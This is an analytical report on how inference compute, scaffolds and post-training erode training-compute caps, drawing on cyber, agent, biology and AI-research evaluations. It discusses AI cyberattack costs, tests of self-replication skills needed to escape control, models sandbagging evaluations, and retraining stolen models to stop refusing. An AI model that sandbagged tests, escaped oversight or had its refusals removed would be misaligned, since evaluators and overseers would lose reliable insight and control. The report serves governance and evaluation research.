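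Adding more AI judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on one maths test were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

This ceiling does not apply to formal mathematics, because a proof-checking program rejects wrong proofs. Dangerous tasks vary in how easily attempts can be checked. A hacker can often test an attack on a copy of the target system, while someone trying to make a biological weapon would need laboratory work to test each idea. Repeated sampling should therefore help the hacker much more.

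### Early estimates of the exchange rate

The exchange rate between training and inference is how many orders of magnitude of extra inference compute can replace one order of magnitude of training compute. At a rate of 1.4, offsetting a tenfold cut in training compute takes 25 times as much inference compute.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the rate for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, and varied how much each model searched when playing. On the largest board, ten times as much training compute replaced about 15 times as much search, a rate of 1.2. Jones had expected inference to need much less compute than training and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones suggests this is because a search only has to find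 a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. Each model's playing strength rose along an S-shaped curve as the search grew, and eventually levelled off.

AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for competitive programming, is an early example with language models. It wrote many programs for each problem, discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement, and submitted up to ten of the rest. Davidson and colleagues note that a version with 300 million parameters and a million samples per problem beat one with 9 billion parameters and 1,000 samples, though the larger version took about 100 times as much compute to train. Taking 1,000 times as many samples therefore more than made up for the smaller training run, a rate of at most 1.5 orders of magnitude more samples per order of magnitude less training compute.

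The rate looks better when counted in FLOP. Each sample from the smaller model took about one-thirtieth of the compute, assuming that the programs were equally long. The smaller model therefore used only about 33 times as much inference compute as the larger one, a rate of at most 0.75. The earlier rate is useful for working out how much more to run a small model, and this one for comparing the inference compute that two models need for the same result.

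In 2023 Villalobos and Atkinson compared several methods and estimated how far each could go before it stopped working. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their estimates, including these three, converted here from orders of magnitude.

| Method | Most training compute it can replace | Extra inference compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search in games | 40 times | 40 times |
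| Repeated sampling with cheap checking | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| Repeated sampling with expensive checking | 10 times | 28 times |

Their rule of thumb was that each method can save about one order of magnitude of training or inference compute in exchange for somewhat more than one order of magnitude of the other. Combining methods can extend this range. When checking answers takes little compute, a far larger trade is possible, although at a worse rate.

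Snell and colleagues asked whether a developer should use extra compute to train a larger model or to run a smaller one for longer. They compared a Google model, PaLM 2-S*, with one that had about 14 times as many parameters and had trained on the same amount of text. To make the total compute equal, they let the smaller model multiply its inference compute by

M + 3 × (D / T) × (M − 1)

Here M is how many times larger the bigger model is (14), D is the number of pretraining tokens and T is the number of tokens that users will generate over the model's life. The factor of 3 appears because a token takes 6 FLOP per parameter in training and 2 in use. The smaller model gets only 16 times its normal inference compute if users generate 22 times as many tokens as the model trained on, and about 258 times if they generate 0.16 times as many.

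On easy and medium competition maths problems, the smaller model with extra inference often outperformed the larger one, especially when users generated few tokens. On the hardest problems, extra inference helped very little, and the larger model was usually better. Snell and colleagues had to fine-tune the smaller model to revise its answers and to check solutions, because models at the time were bad at both.

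*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports a more dramatic result, in which a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on a maths test. The 1 billion figure excludes the separate reward model that guided the small model. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses a simple mathematical model to reach a conclusion similar to that of Snell and colleagues, that extra inference beats extra training when the reward model is good and the task is easy enough.

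Developers did not design most of these models for heavy inference. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that a developer who plans to sample repeatedly should pretrain a smaller model on more text. A developer working under a cap would have a strong reason to do this, so the early estimates may understate what inference could add.

### An estimate from public test results

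*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, August 2026), written as part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates the exchange rate between training and inference compute for recent models. The study combines test results from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The four main tests cover science questions (GPQA Diamond), competition maths, very hard expert questions and reasoning about long documents. Ruiloba Portilla grouped the results by the number of tokens each model wrote and averaged the ten best scores in each group.

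Models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget. Using more inference tokens also raised scores, but with diminishing returns. When Ruiloba Portilla plotted training compute against inference tokens, the combinations that gave the same score formed a rough L. Near the corner, more inference can make up for less training. Along the arms, where either training compute or inference tokens are scarce, adding more of the other barely raises the score.

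#### Checking the headline figure

The study's main estimate is that saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. This is based on the number of tokens models needed to score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, which was 111,300 for models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP and 1.6 million for models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP. But 1.6 million is only 14.4 times 111,300, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, while 1.4 orders of magnitude would be a ratio of 25. The long-document test gives a rate of about 1, which is also closer to 1.16 than to 1.4.

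Counting FLOP instead of tokens lowers the rate further, because a model trained with less compute is usually smaller. Under the rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has about a third of the parameters. Inference would then take about 4.5 times as many FLOP, a rate of 0.7. Real models don't always follow this rule, so the correction could be smaller. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that counting tokens is imprecise for this reason.

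These figures are approximate. The ranges of training compute were half an order of magnitude wide, so two models counted as one order apart could be anywhere from half an order to one and a half orders apart. The figures also compare different models rather than the same model running for longer. Models that write more have often had more reasoning training, so some of the effect that the exchange rate attributes to inference may come from better training.

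#### One pair of models

A cleaner comparison in the study uses two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger took about nine times as much compute to train. Each model has settings for how much it reasons, so Ruiloba Portilla could measure how much extra reasoning raised each model's score.

The larger model scored higher at every budget, but which model gained more from extra reasoning depended on the test. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, a test of using tools in conversations with customers, the smaller model gained more. The larger model generally gained more on harder tests. Each estimate comes from only two reasoning settings, so the exact ratios are unreliable.

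These results suggest that inference replaces training less effectively on harder and longer tasks, although Ruiloba Portilla concludes the opposite. If a small model gains less from extra reasoning on hard tasks, it needs even more inference to catch up with a large one, and may never do so. That would agree with Snell and colleagues' results on hard maths problems.

#### Plateaus and trends

Ruiloba Portilla also compared models released in different half-years. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, but returns to extra tokens diminished in every period, and scores stopped rising beyond some point. The best-scoring model generally used more tokens in later periods, most clearly on the maths test and the expert questions.

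The study contradicts itself about whether the gain from each additional token has grown. The summary and the main analysis find no consistent trend, though the gain fell steadily on the maths test. The conclusion says the gain is rising on some tests, and the appendix describes a chart as evidence that it is rising on most. The main analysis fits the reported results best.

The plateaus are also hard to interpret. If the model that wrote the most tokens did not get the best score, it may have been a worse model. A plateau can also appear because the best models already answer nearly every question they could reasonably get right. Neither case shows that a given model would stop improving if it ran longer.

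Ruiloba Portilla says the main limitation is a lack of data, which makes it impossible to tell whether the exchange rate is changing. Most of the tests involve science or answers that are easy to check, and the training compute of many models is a guess. The study also leaves out repeated sampling with a checker, the method for which Villalobos and Atkinson found the widest range.

### Can a 10²⁴ FLOP model match a 10²⁷ one?

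Ord warns that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might use 10,000 times more inference compute to perform like one trained with 10²⁷. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of Ord's paper, suggests a rule of thumb for such estimates:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of inference

Increasing inference compute by four orders of magnitude then has the same effect as increasing training compute by 2.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 630. Ord rounds this up to 1,000 in his example.

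Ruiloba Portilla thinks the newer data slightly weaken Ord's argument, but the exchange rate gives little support for this. At a rate of 1.4, the same 10,000-fold increase in inference would be equivalent to about 700 times more training compute. At the corrected rate of 1.16, it would be equivalent to about 2,800 times more, which is well above Ord's figure. Ruiloba Portilla and Ord disagree mainly about how much extra inference a model can use before it stops improving.

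| Increase in inference before gains stop | Worth in training compute at a rate of 1.4 | Worth in training compute at a rate of 1.16 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5 times | 7 times |
| 100 times | 27 times | 53 times |
| 1,000 times | 140 times | 390 times |
| 10,000 times | 720 times | 2,800 times |

Raising the plateau from 100 times to 10,000 times multiplies the result by at least 27, while changing the rate from 1.4 to 1.16 multiplies it by at most four.

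The risk under a cap also depends on how far the gains from extra inference continue. On the invented danger-onset curve from the first section, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP carried a 9 percent chance of allowing a dangerous system. Suppose that curve assumed ordinary use. At a rate of 1.4, the chance rises to about 35 percent if gains stop after 100 times more inference, and to about 72 percent if they continue to 10,000 times. An estimate of danger-onset compute should therefore state how much inference it assumes.

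#### Where the gains stop

Ord accepts that many current methods reach a plateau. The earlier version of the paper says that a GPT-4-level model might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute well. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* says that training and inference compute can be traded for each other only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude. In METR's tests, giving Claude Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

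Ord's main evidence that plateaus can move is OpenAI's o3. On a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, o3 used up to 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model at the time. Ord told 80,000 Hours that o3 wrote as much text as the entire *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve one puzzle that a ten-year-old could do in minutes. This shows that a model can keep working productively for a very long time. But o3 was also a much better model than o1-mini, so the comparison doesn't show that the extra compute had the same effect as a thousandfold increase in training compute. Most of the difference in score was between the two models, and o3's own scores ranged only from 76 to 88 percent.

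A plateau may also come from how someone runs the model. *Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* tested up to 12 leading models on seven hard tests, with larger token budgets, summaries of earlier work and repeated chances to submit an answer. It warns that a low score at a single tight token budget may reflect the test's set-up rather than the model's ability.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that models may use more inference simply because they are doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if people did them. It predicts that a model's cost will grow in proportion to the length of the task at first, then much faster as the task approaches the limit of the model's ability, and that more capable models will reach that point later. The prediction is illustrated with made-up data, but it fits the growth in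 useful token budgets that Ruiloba Portilla found.

On this evidence, Ord's 10,000-fold example is most plausible for tasks whose answers can be checked easily and reliably. Villalobos and Atkinson thought that inference could replace up to three orders of magnitude of training compute on such tasks, but that this would take a million times more inference rather than 10,000 times more. For hard tasks without a good checker, one order of magnitude is a more realistic estimate. Later reasoning training could still teach an existing model to use much more inference, so a plateau measured when a cap takes effect may not last.

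### One task or a billion

A company that serves many users has a strong reason not to rely on extreme amounts of inference, because it pays for training once but for inference every time someone uses the model. In the interview, Ord gives the example of an AI worker that might have cost $1 an hour but could cost $10,000 an hour if the developer replaced training with inference.

Epoch AI shows how a company can reduce its total compute. Suppose it uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference. If the exchange rate is 1, it can use ten times as much compute for training and a tenth as much for inference without changing performance, so the total falls from 101 units to 20. At that rate, the total is lowest when training and inference use equal amounts. A cap on training compute would prevent a company already at the limit from making this reduction.

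Someone with one harmful task, by contrast, could generate thousands of answers for little money. By the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would have about 90 billion parameters. A normal answer of 10,000 tokens would take about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 10,000 such answers would take about 2 × 10¹⁹, or one fifty-thousandth of the training compute. If 10²⁴ FLOP cost a million dollars, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates, the 10,000 answers would cost about $20.

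Generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does, so the real cost would probably be several times higher, but still trivial. Even if each attempt took 10 million tokens, as a long agent task might, 10,000 attempts would cost about $20,000 at the same price. By contrast, a company would pay about $20 billion a day to give each of a billion users one daily answer that used 10,000 times the normal inference.

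The cost of reaching a given level of performance is also falling quickly, as Epoch AI points out in its reply to Ord. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of a fixed score on a broad set of tests has fallen by a median factor of 73 per year, although other ways of averaging give very different rates.

Ord applies this to stolen and openly published models. A model that needs a lot of inference to perform well is less valuable to a thief who wants to run a large business with it, because the thief still has to pay for the inference. That expense hardly matters to someone who wants help with a single weapon, and more models become good enough for that person to use. Their harder problem is likely to be picking the one useful answer out of 10,000.

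## The size of the gains on dangerous capabilities

Most of the gains described so far were measured on tests of maths, science and coding, but people propose caps on training compute to prevent cyberattacks, assistance with biological weapons, AI systems that operate outside human control, and AI that speeds up the development of more dangerous AI. Of these dangers, cyberattacks are the one with the best evidence, partly because a computer can check whether an attack has worked.

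### Cyberattacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, relies heavily on capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests in which AISI and Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, gave models much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The newest models, from November 2025, could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget, while older models gained less. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

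*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined AISI's results for ten models on 71 of these tasks. All ten models' success rates were still rising at 50 million tokens. Newer models almost always gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens. A token budget large enough to test one generation of models may therefore be too small for the next.

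Capture-the-flag tasks mostly test one skill at a time. For a longer test, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the token limit.

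AISI soon received a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. It also completed a second network, which no model had managed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI does not say how the two versions differ, though further post-training seems likely. With only ten attempts each, the rise on The Last Ones could be luck, but the success on the second network makes a real improvement more plausible.

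The same article has a small but clear example of how a token limit can make a model look less capable than it is. AISI has six cyber tasks that would take an expert at least eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, it solved the sixth every time too.

Better scaffolds also help. For AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, researchers spent two weeks improving one leading model's tools and instructions for cyber tasks. Its success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and it needed only about 13 percent as many tokens to reach 25 percent success. The report leaves unclear whether AISI measured the gain on the tasks it had used to tune the scaffold, which would exaggerate the result. Still, the gain is larger than strong models now usually get from elaborate scaffolds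 on coding tests. This may be because developers have trained models less on hacking than on coding, leaving more for a scaffold to add.

#### Converting the gains into training compute

None of these results gives a proper compute-equivalent gain. AISI does not name the model in the scaffold experiment, and developers have not published the training compute of the other models. There is also no series of plain models with known training compute to compare these models with on the same tasks.

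The improved scaffold reduced token use by a factor of about 7.7. At the previous section's exchange rates between training and inference, 1.16 and 1.4, that would be very roughly equivalent to using 4 to 6 times as much training compute. But those rates come from a science exam, and nobody has measured the rate for hacking.

DeepSeek's models look more promising because their training compute is known. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested them on Cybench, a public set of 39 capture-the-flag challenges. V4-Flash solved 76.1 percent of the challenges with a spending limit of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4 percent with a limit of $2.10. V4-Pro, which took about four times as much compute to pretrain, solved only 43.9 percent with a limit of $0.75.

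V4-Pro costs more per token, and its attempts cost $0.57 on average, so the limit probably cut many of them short. We therefore can't conclude that V4-Flash is better at hacking, or calculate a compute-equivalent gain from this comparison. But V4-Flash, which used less training compute, was the better choice for an attacker with less than a dollar to spend on each attempt.

Kassianik and colleagues also tested models on a defensive task, investigating records of past attacks. Doubling V4-Flash's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0 to 73.9 percent. They found that success depended more on choosing the right searches than on spending more.

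### What a successful attack costs

Even if a cap on training does not stop attackers, the cost of inference might. Scher, one of the researchers behind the draft treaty, doubts this and cites a cost of roughly $24 per successful exploit. An exploit is a working method of taking advantage of a security flaw. The cost per success depends on how often attempts fail:

cost per success = average cost per attempt / success rate

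An attempt that costs $5 and works one time in five, for example, has a cost per success of $25.

The main objection is that the $24 cost of an easy exploit is a poor guide to the cost of a catastrophic attack. Such an attack would probably be at or beyond the limit of what current models can do, where attempts take longer and fail more often.

Costs rise with difficulty. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, most models cost between $1 and $4 per solved challenge. AISI's attempts with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and Irregular's most expensive attempts cost nearly $100. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives prices for a 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones.

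| Model | Cost of one attempt | Progress on the 32-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About $85 | 16 steps on average |
| GLM-5.2 | About $46 | About as far as Claude Opus 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | Less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro are open-weight models, so anyone can download their parameters. V4-Pro's low price does not help an attacker who needs the whole attack to work, because the cost per success is infinite if no attempt succeeds. But on shorter tasks, V4-Pro was about as good as Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. On the tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

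AISI does not give a price for Mythos Preview. If it cost ten times as much as Opus 4.6, its first version would cost about $2,800 per completed attack. That is over a hundred times Scher's figure, but a small criminal group could still afford it.

For harder tasks, the cost could rise very steeply, because the success rate grows only with the logarithm of the budget. Suppose a model succeeds 10 percent of the time and each doubling of its budget adds 5 points. Reaching 50 percent would take eight doublings, so each attempt would cost 256 times as much and each success about 51 times as much. An attacker could often do better by starting again than by continuing a long attempt. AISI expects the cost per success to fall and then rise as the budget grows, and its results fit that pattern. It expects the rise because a growing share of long attempts are ones in which the model has already made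 a fatal mistake.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents can do damage without being expert hackers. Many small or unusual systems have been safe because attacking them took too much human effort. If an exploit costs $24, attacking thousands of these systems at once may become worthwhile.

Scher's figure is therefore good evidence that inference costs will not prevent large numbers of simple attacks, but weaker evidence that they will not prevent a single catastrophic one. Even against a catastrophic attack, the main protection today seems to be that models fail, rather than the expense of trying. A 100-million-token attempt by V4-Pro takes roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a millionth of the model's pretraining compute.

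### Operating without human control

An AI system that escaped human control would have to carry out long tasks on its own, such as obtaining money and computing power. METR (2024) studied how much post-training and scaffolds improved GPT-4 on 195 agent tasks, including repairing servers, building simple web services and finding answers online. None of the tasks was meant to be dangerous.

| GPT-4 agent | Success rate |
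|---|---|
| Pretrained model, simple scaffold | 5% |
| OpenAI's June 2023 version, simple scaffold | 30% |
| The same version with METR's best scaffold | 38% |

METR's best scaffold had more tools and better instructions. It also generated eight possible actions at every step and chose among them using a reward model trained on nearly 9,000 human ratings. Even so, the gain from 30 to 38 percent was not statistically significant.

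METR found that OpenAI's post-training improved the results about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 did. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. If GPT-4 took ten times as much, as Davidson and colleagues assumed, then post-training was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training compute, and METR's own improvements were equivalent to about a twofold increase (10^(8/26) ≈ 2). These estimates are rough, partly because GPT-3.5 Turbo had also been through post-training.

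METR may have overestimated the gain from post-training, because it spent only a day or two getting the pretrained model to act as an agent. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited public service, so it may also have underestimated the gain from its own work. METR suspected that dangerous tasks would leave more room for improvement, since OpenAI had probably trained less on them. AISI's later scaffold result is consistent with that.

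METR gained little from quadrupling Claude Opus 4.5's token budget, so extra tokens may help newer models less on METR's tasks than on cyber tasks. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and it tested the larger budget with only one model and scaffold.

AISI has also tested skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, such as buying computing power and passing identity checks. The best success rate on 11 of these tasks rose from under 5 percent in early 2023 to over 60 percent in mid-2025. The models did better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves and keeping their access. These figures compare different models, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from post-training.

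In the real world, a model may not be able to try again after failing. With a 30 percent chance of success per attempt, ten independent attempts have a 97 percent chance of at least one success. If the first failure alerts someone who shuts the model down, the chance stays at 30 percent. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so more inference compute may help less outside the laboratory. Detection matters less for an attacker who can move on to another target.

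### AI research

Barnett's definition of a dangerous system includes one that can substantially help to develop another dangerous one. AISI's trends report covers simplified AI research tasks, but it compares successive models and does not test the same model at different budgets. The nearest substitutes are tests of coding and maths, skills that AI researchers use constantly.

McFadyen and colleagues gave six models larger budgets on five such general tests. The budget increases differed greatly, so the last column below, calculated from the others, adjusts for them.

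| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
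| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that models already achieve most of the available gains at the usual budgets on the two software tests, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. This is doubtful for TerminalBench, because the budget rose by less than half and all six models were still improving at the limit. If scores kept rising at the same rate, a tenfold increase in the budget would add about 9 points, nearly as much as on FrontierMath. The FrontierMath estimate is also uncertain, since it comes from only 12 problems.

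On SWE-Bench Pro, the models seem to have stopped producing new answers before they used up their token budget. More than 90 percent of unsuccessful attempts ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. On TerminalBench, more than a third of unsuccessful attempts used up the whole budget.

AI research probably includes tasks of both kinds. A computer can quickly check whether a new version of a program runs faster. Checking whether a new training method works takes an experiment, which may use a lot of compute, and deciding which experiments are worth running takes judgement. Extra inference should help most with making programs faster. These tests are too indirect to support a general figure for AI research, and such a figure would hide the differences between tasks.

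### Biological weapons

In biology, most of AISI's published results compare models with human experts, or people who use AI with people who do not. In one study, non-experts wrote plans for a difficult laboratory procedure involving viruses. Those with access to leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan as those with only the internet. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, about 54 percent of the AI group would have. AISI also reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, though they may also have been more determined.

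These studies suggest that AI can be a real help to someone without training. They measure how much a model adds to an internet search. Because they don't compare the same model with and without an enhancement, they can't be used to calculate the enhancement's compute-equivalent gain.

Of the general tests, HealthBench may be the closest to planning a biological attack, since medical advice also has no answer that a computer can easily check. Even 600 times as many tokens barely improved the scores. When McFadyen and colleagues split the budget between ten separate attempts, the chance of at least one good answer rose from 50 to 78 percent. But they identified the good answers with grading criteria written by doctors. A novice planning a biological attack would have no such criteria, which fits the earlier argument that repeated attempts help a hacker more than they help such a novice.

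Other enhancements may matter more for biology. Search tools have made models better at gathering the information needed for biological design, although AISI found that the models still struggled to complete a design. Fine-tuning could also teach a model practical knowledge that is scarce in its pretraining data.

AISI's research on political persuasion suggests that fine-tuning can work even where a computer cannot check the result. AISI measured how much people's views changed after they talked to a model. Larger models were more persuasive, but training a model specifically to persuade made more difference than increasing its size. Small open models with this training could rival larger, more expensive ones. AISI plotted persuasiveness against pretraining compute, which is most of what is needed to calculate a compute-equivalent gain. But its summary does not give the slope, so the size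 of the gain remains unknown.

For cyberattacks, the training compute at which AI becomes dangerous depends heavily on how much inference compute the attacker can use, whereas for biological weapons it probably depends more on post-training, tools and what the user can do in a laboratory.

### Why the scores are lower bounds

A test can show that a model is able to do a task, but not that it is unable to, because someone else might get it to succeed where the testers failed. AISI acknowledges that it often cannot fine-tune the models it tests, does not use as much inference as it could, and does not always build a special scaffold. In its long-running series of cyber tests, it keeps the limit at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old and new models. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30 percent with 50 million,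 which could change a decision about whether the model is safe.

Refusals can completely hide a model's abilities. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at the Cybench challenges, so Kassianik and colleagues recorded a score of zero. Someone who stole the model's parameters could probably train it to stop refusing.

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models can do this when told to, but saw no sign of them doing it spontaneously in more than 2,700 records of past tests. For GPT-5, METR (2025) used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs of sandbagging. It also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the test results could be misleading. Outside evaluators' confidence can therefore depend partly on what the developer tells them.

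A score can exaggerate the danger in the real world even if it is a lower bound on what a model can do in a test. The simulated networks are easier to attack than well-defended real ones, and test designers usually plant the weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a newer set of tests that uses real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was right. In the runs without feedback, counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most of their tests.

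Evaluators who conclude that a model is safe because it failed a test are assuming that nobody will later get much better performance from it. METR's 2024 study gave this assumption some support. METR tentatively concluded that large further gains are hard to get once a developer has trained a model well as an agent, but it still recommended a safety margin for later improvements. AISI's cyber results are less reassuring, since larger budgets and a newer version of the same model both revealed abilities that earlier tests had missed.

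Evaluators can reduce the problem by using advantages that ordinary users lack, such as permission to fine-tune the model or a version of it that doesn't refuse requests. AISI also suggests using shorter runs to predict what a model would do with a larger budget. Neither approach accounts for methods that nobody has invented yet.

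## How the gains combine and how fast the compute needed is falling

An AI system can combine better pretraining data, reasoning training, a scaffold and a large inference budget. Someone setting a cap on training compute needs to know how large their combined gain is and how quickly developers add new improvements.

### Why multiplying the gains overstates them

Multiplying separate compute-equivalent gains assumes that each enhancement helps as much on top of the others as it does alone. But enhancements often overlap, as two search tools do, and a model has less room to improve as it approaches the best possible score.

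The few direct measurements of how gains combine come from pretraining. The small Transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments contained several improvements over the older LSTM. Their gains multiply to 21.7 when measured one at a time, but together they gave a gain of only 7.9. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined public methods and public datasets from different years to train small models. From 2019 to 2025, better data alone gave a gain of 12 and better methods alone a gain of 3.7, which multiply to 44. The joint gain was about 15, or 1.57 times per year.

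In both studies, the combined gain, measured in orders of magnitude, was about 70 percent of what multiplying the separate gains would predict. Lifland and colleagues used only about 52 percent in their forecast for post-training. They combined many more techniques, so a larger discount is reasonable, but they chose it mostly by intuition.

Enhancements can also reinforce each other. Reasoning training taught models to make good use of far more tokens, which made extra inference compute more valuable. The reduction in the training compute needed therefore depends on which enhancements are combined.

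Some totals are too high because they count the same gain twice. The roughly tenfold gain from early reasoning models already includes the effect of longer thinking. Multiplying it by 27, the value of a hundredfold increase in inference at an exchange rate of 1.4, gives 270, but this counts longer thinking twice because it is also part of the hundredfold increase. If reasoning training itself accounts for a factor of 3, the total is closer to 80.

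Hardware can cause a similar mistake. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that better methods were worth about 4 times as much compute per year. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, suspects that this figure includes work to keep more of the chips' capacity in use. Suppose a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity in use drops from 60 to 40 percent, and engineers bring it back to 60. An analyst who counts the new chips as if utilization had never dropped, and also counts the recovery as a 1.5-fold efficiency gain, counts the recovery twice. The recovery doesn't affect a cap in FLOP, because the training run still needs the same number of operations.

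### Yearly rates from statistical models

Most yearly rates measure catch-up progress, which is the fall in the training compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. A rate of 3 means a third of the compute is enough a year later.

The best-known estimate, from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, is that the compute needed to train a language model to a given performance fell by a factor of about 3 per year. They fitted an equation to 231 models released from 2012 to 2023, relating how well each model predicted text to its size, amount of training data and release date. Later models did better for the same size and amount of data, which the researchers attributed to better methods. The study covers only pretraining and ends before reasoning models, so its rate is now mainly of historical interest.

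The equation assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. If developers with more compute also had better methods, for example, the equation cannot reliably separate the effects of compute and methods. Ho writes for Epoch AI that correcting for this could make the estimated rate much faster or up to nine times slower. With updated data, the study's 95 percent interval runs from 1.5 to 64 times per year. A separate 2025 estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker was also 3 times per year, with an interval of 2 to 40.

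Ho and colleagues made a newer estimate with their combined scale of test results. They assumed that

capability = k × log₁₀(compute) + b

where k is the value of a tenfold increase in compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from families of Llama models, whose members differ mainly in compute, and then calculated b for other models. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed falls by a factor of 10^(Δb/k). Their main estimate was 6 times per year, with intervals that ran from 2 to 50 depending on the model family. The estimate of k comes from just 12 models, and small changes to k make a large difference to the result.

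As a check, they looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less training compute. In the median case, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 10 per year, with individual results ranging from 2 to 400. This method can be badly wrong when the two models were released close together. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute, which extrapolates to a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, per year.

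### Scher's frontier lines

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, measured the fall in compute more directly, using models from 2023 to 2025. His estimate includes gains from post-training. It uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time was an average of ten tests, and works as follows:

1. Choose a score and list the models that reach it, in order of release.
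2. Keep each model that used less training compute than every earlier one on the list.
3. Plot the logarithm of their compute against their release dates and fit a straight line.
4. Read the yearly fall in compute from the slope.

A slope of 1.2 orders of magnitude per year, for example, means that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 16 each year. Scher fitted lines for scores from 5 to 65 in steps of five. Only one model had reached 65, so he had 12 lines. Three of them fell by less than a factor of 10 per year. The median was a factor of 16 per year. An average weighted towards the lines he trusted most was 57, which he rounds to 60.

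On the line for a score of 45, the compute needed appeared to fall by a factor of 30,000 per year. Leaving that line out reduces the weighted average from 57 to about 25 but hardly changes the median.

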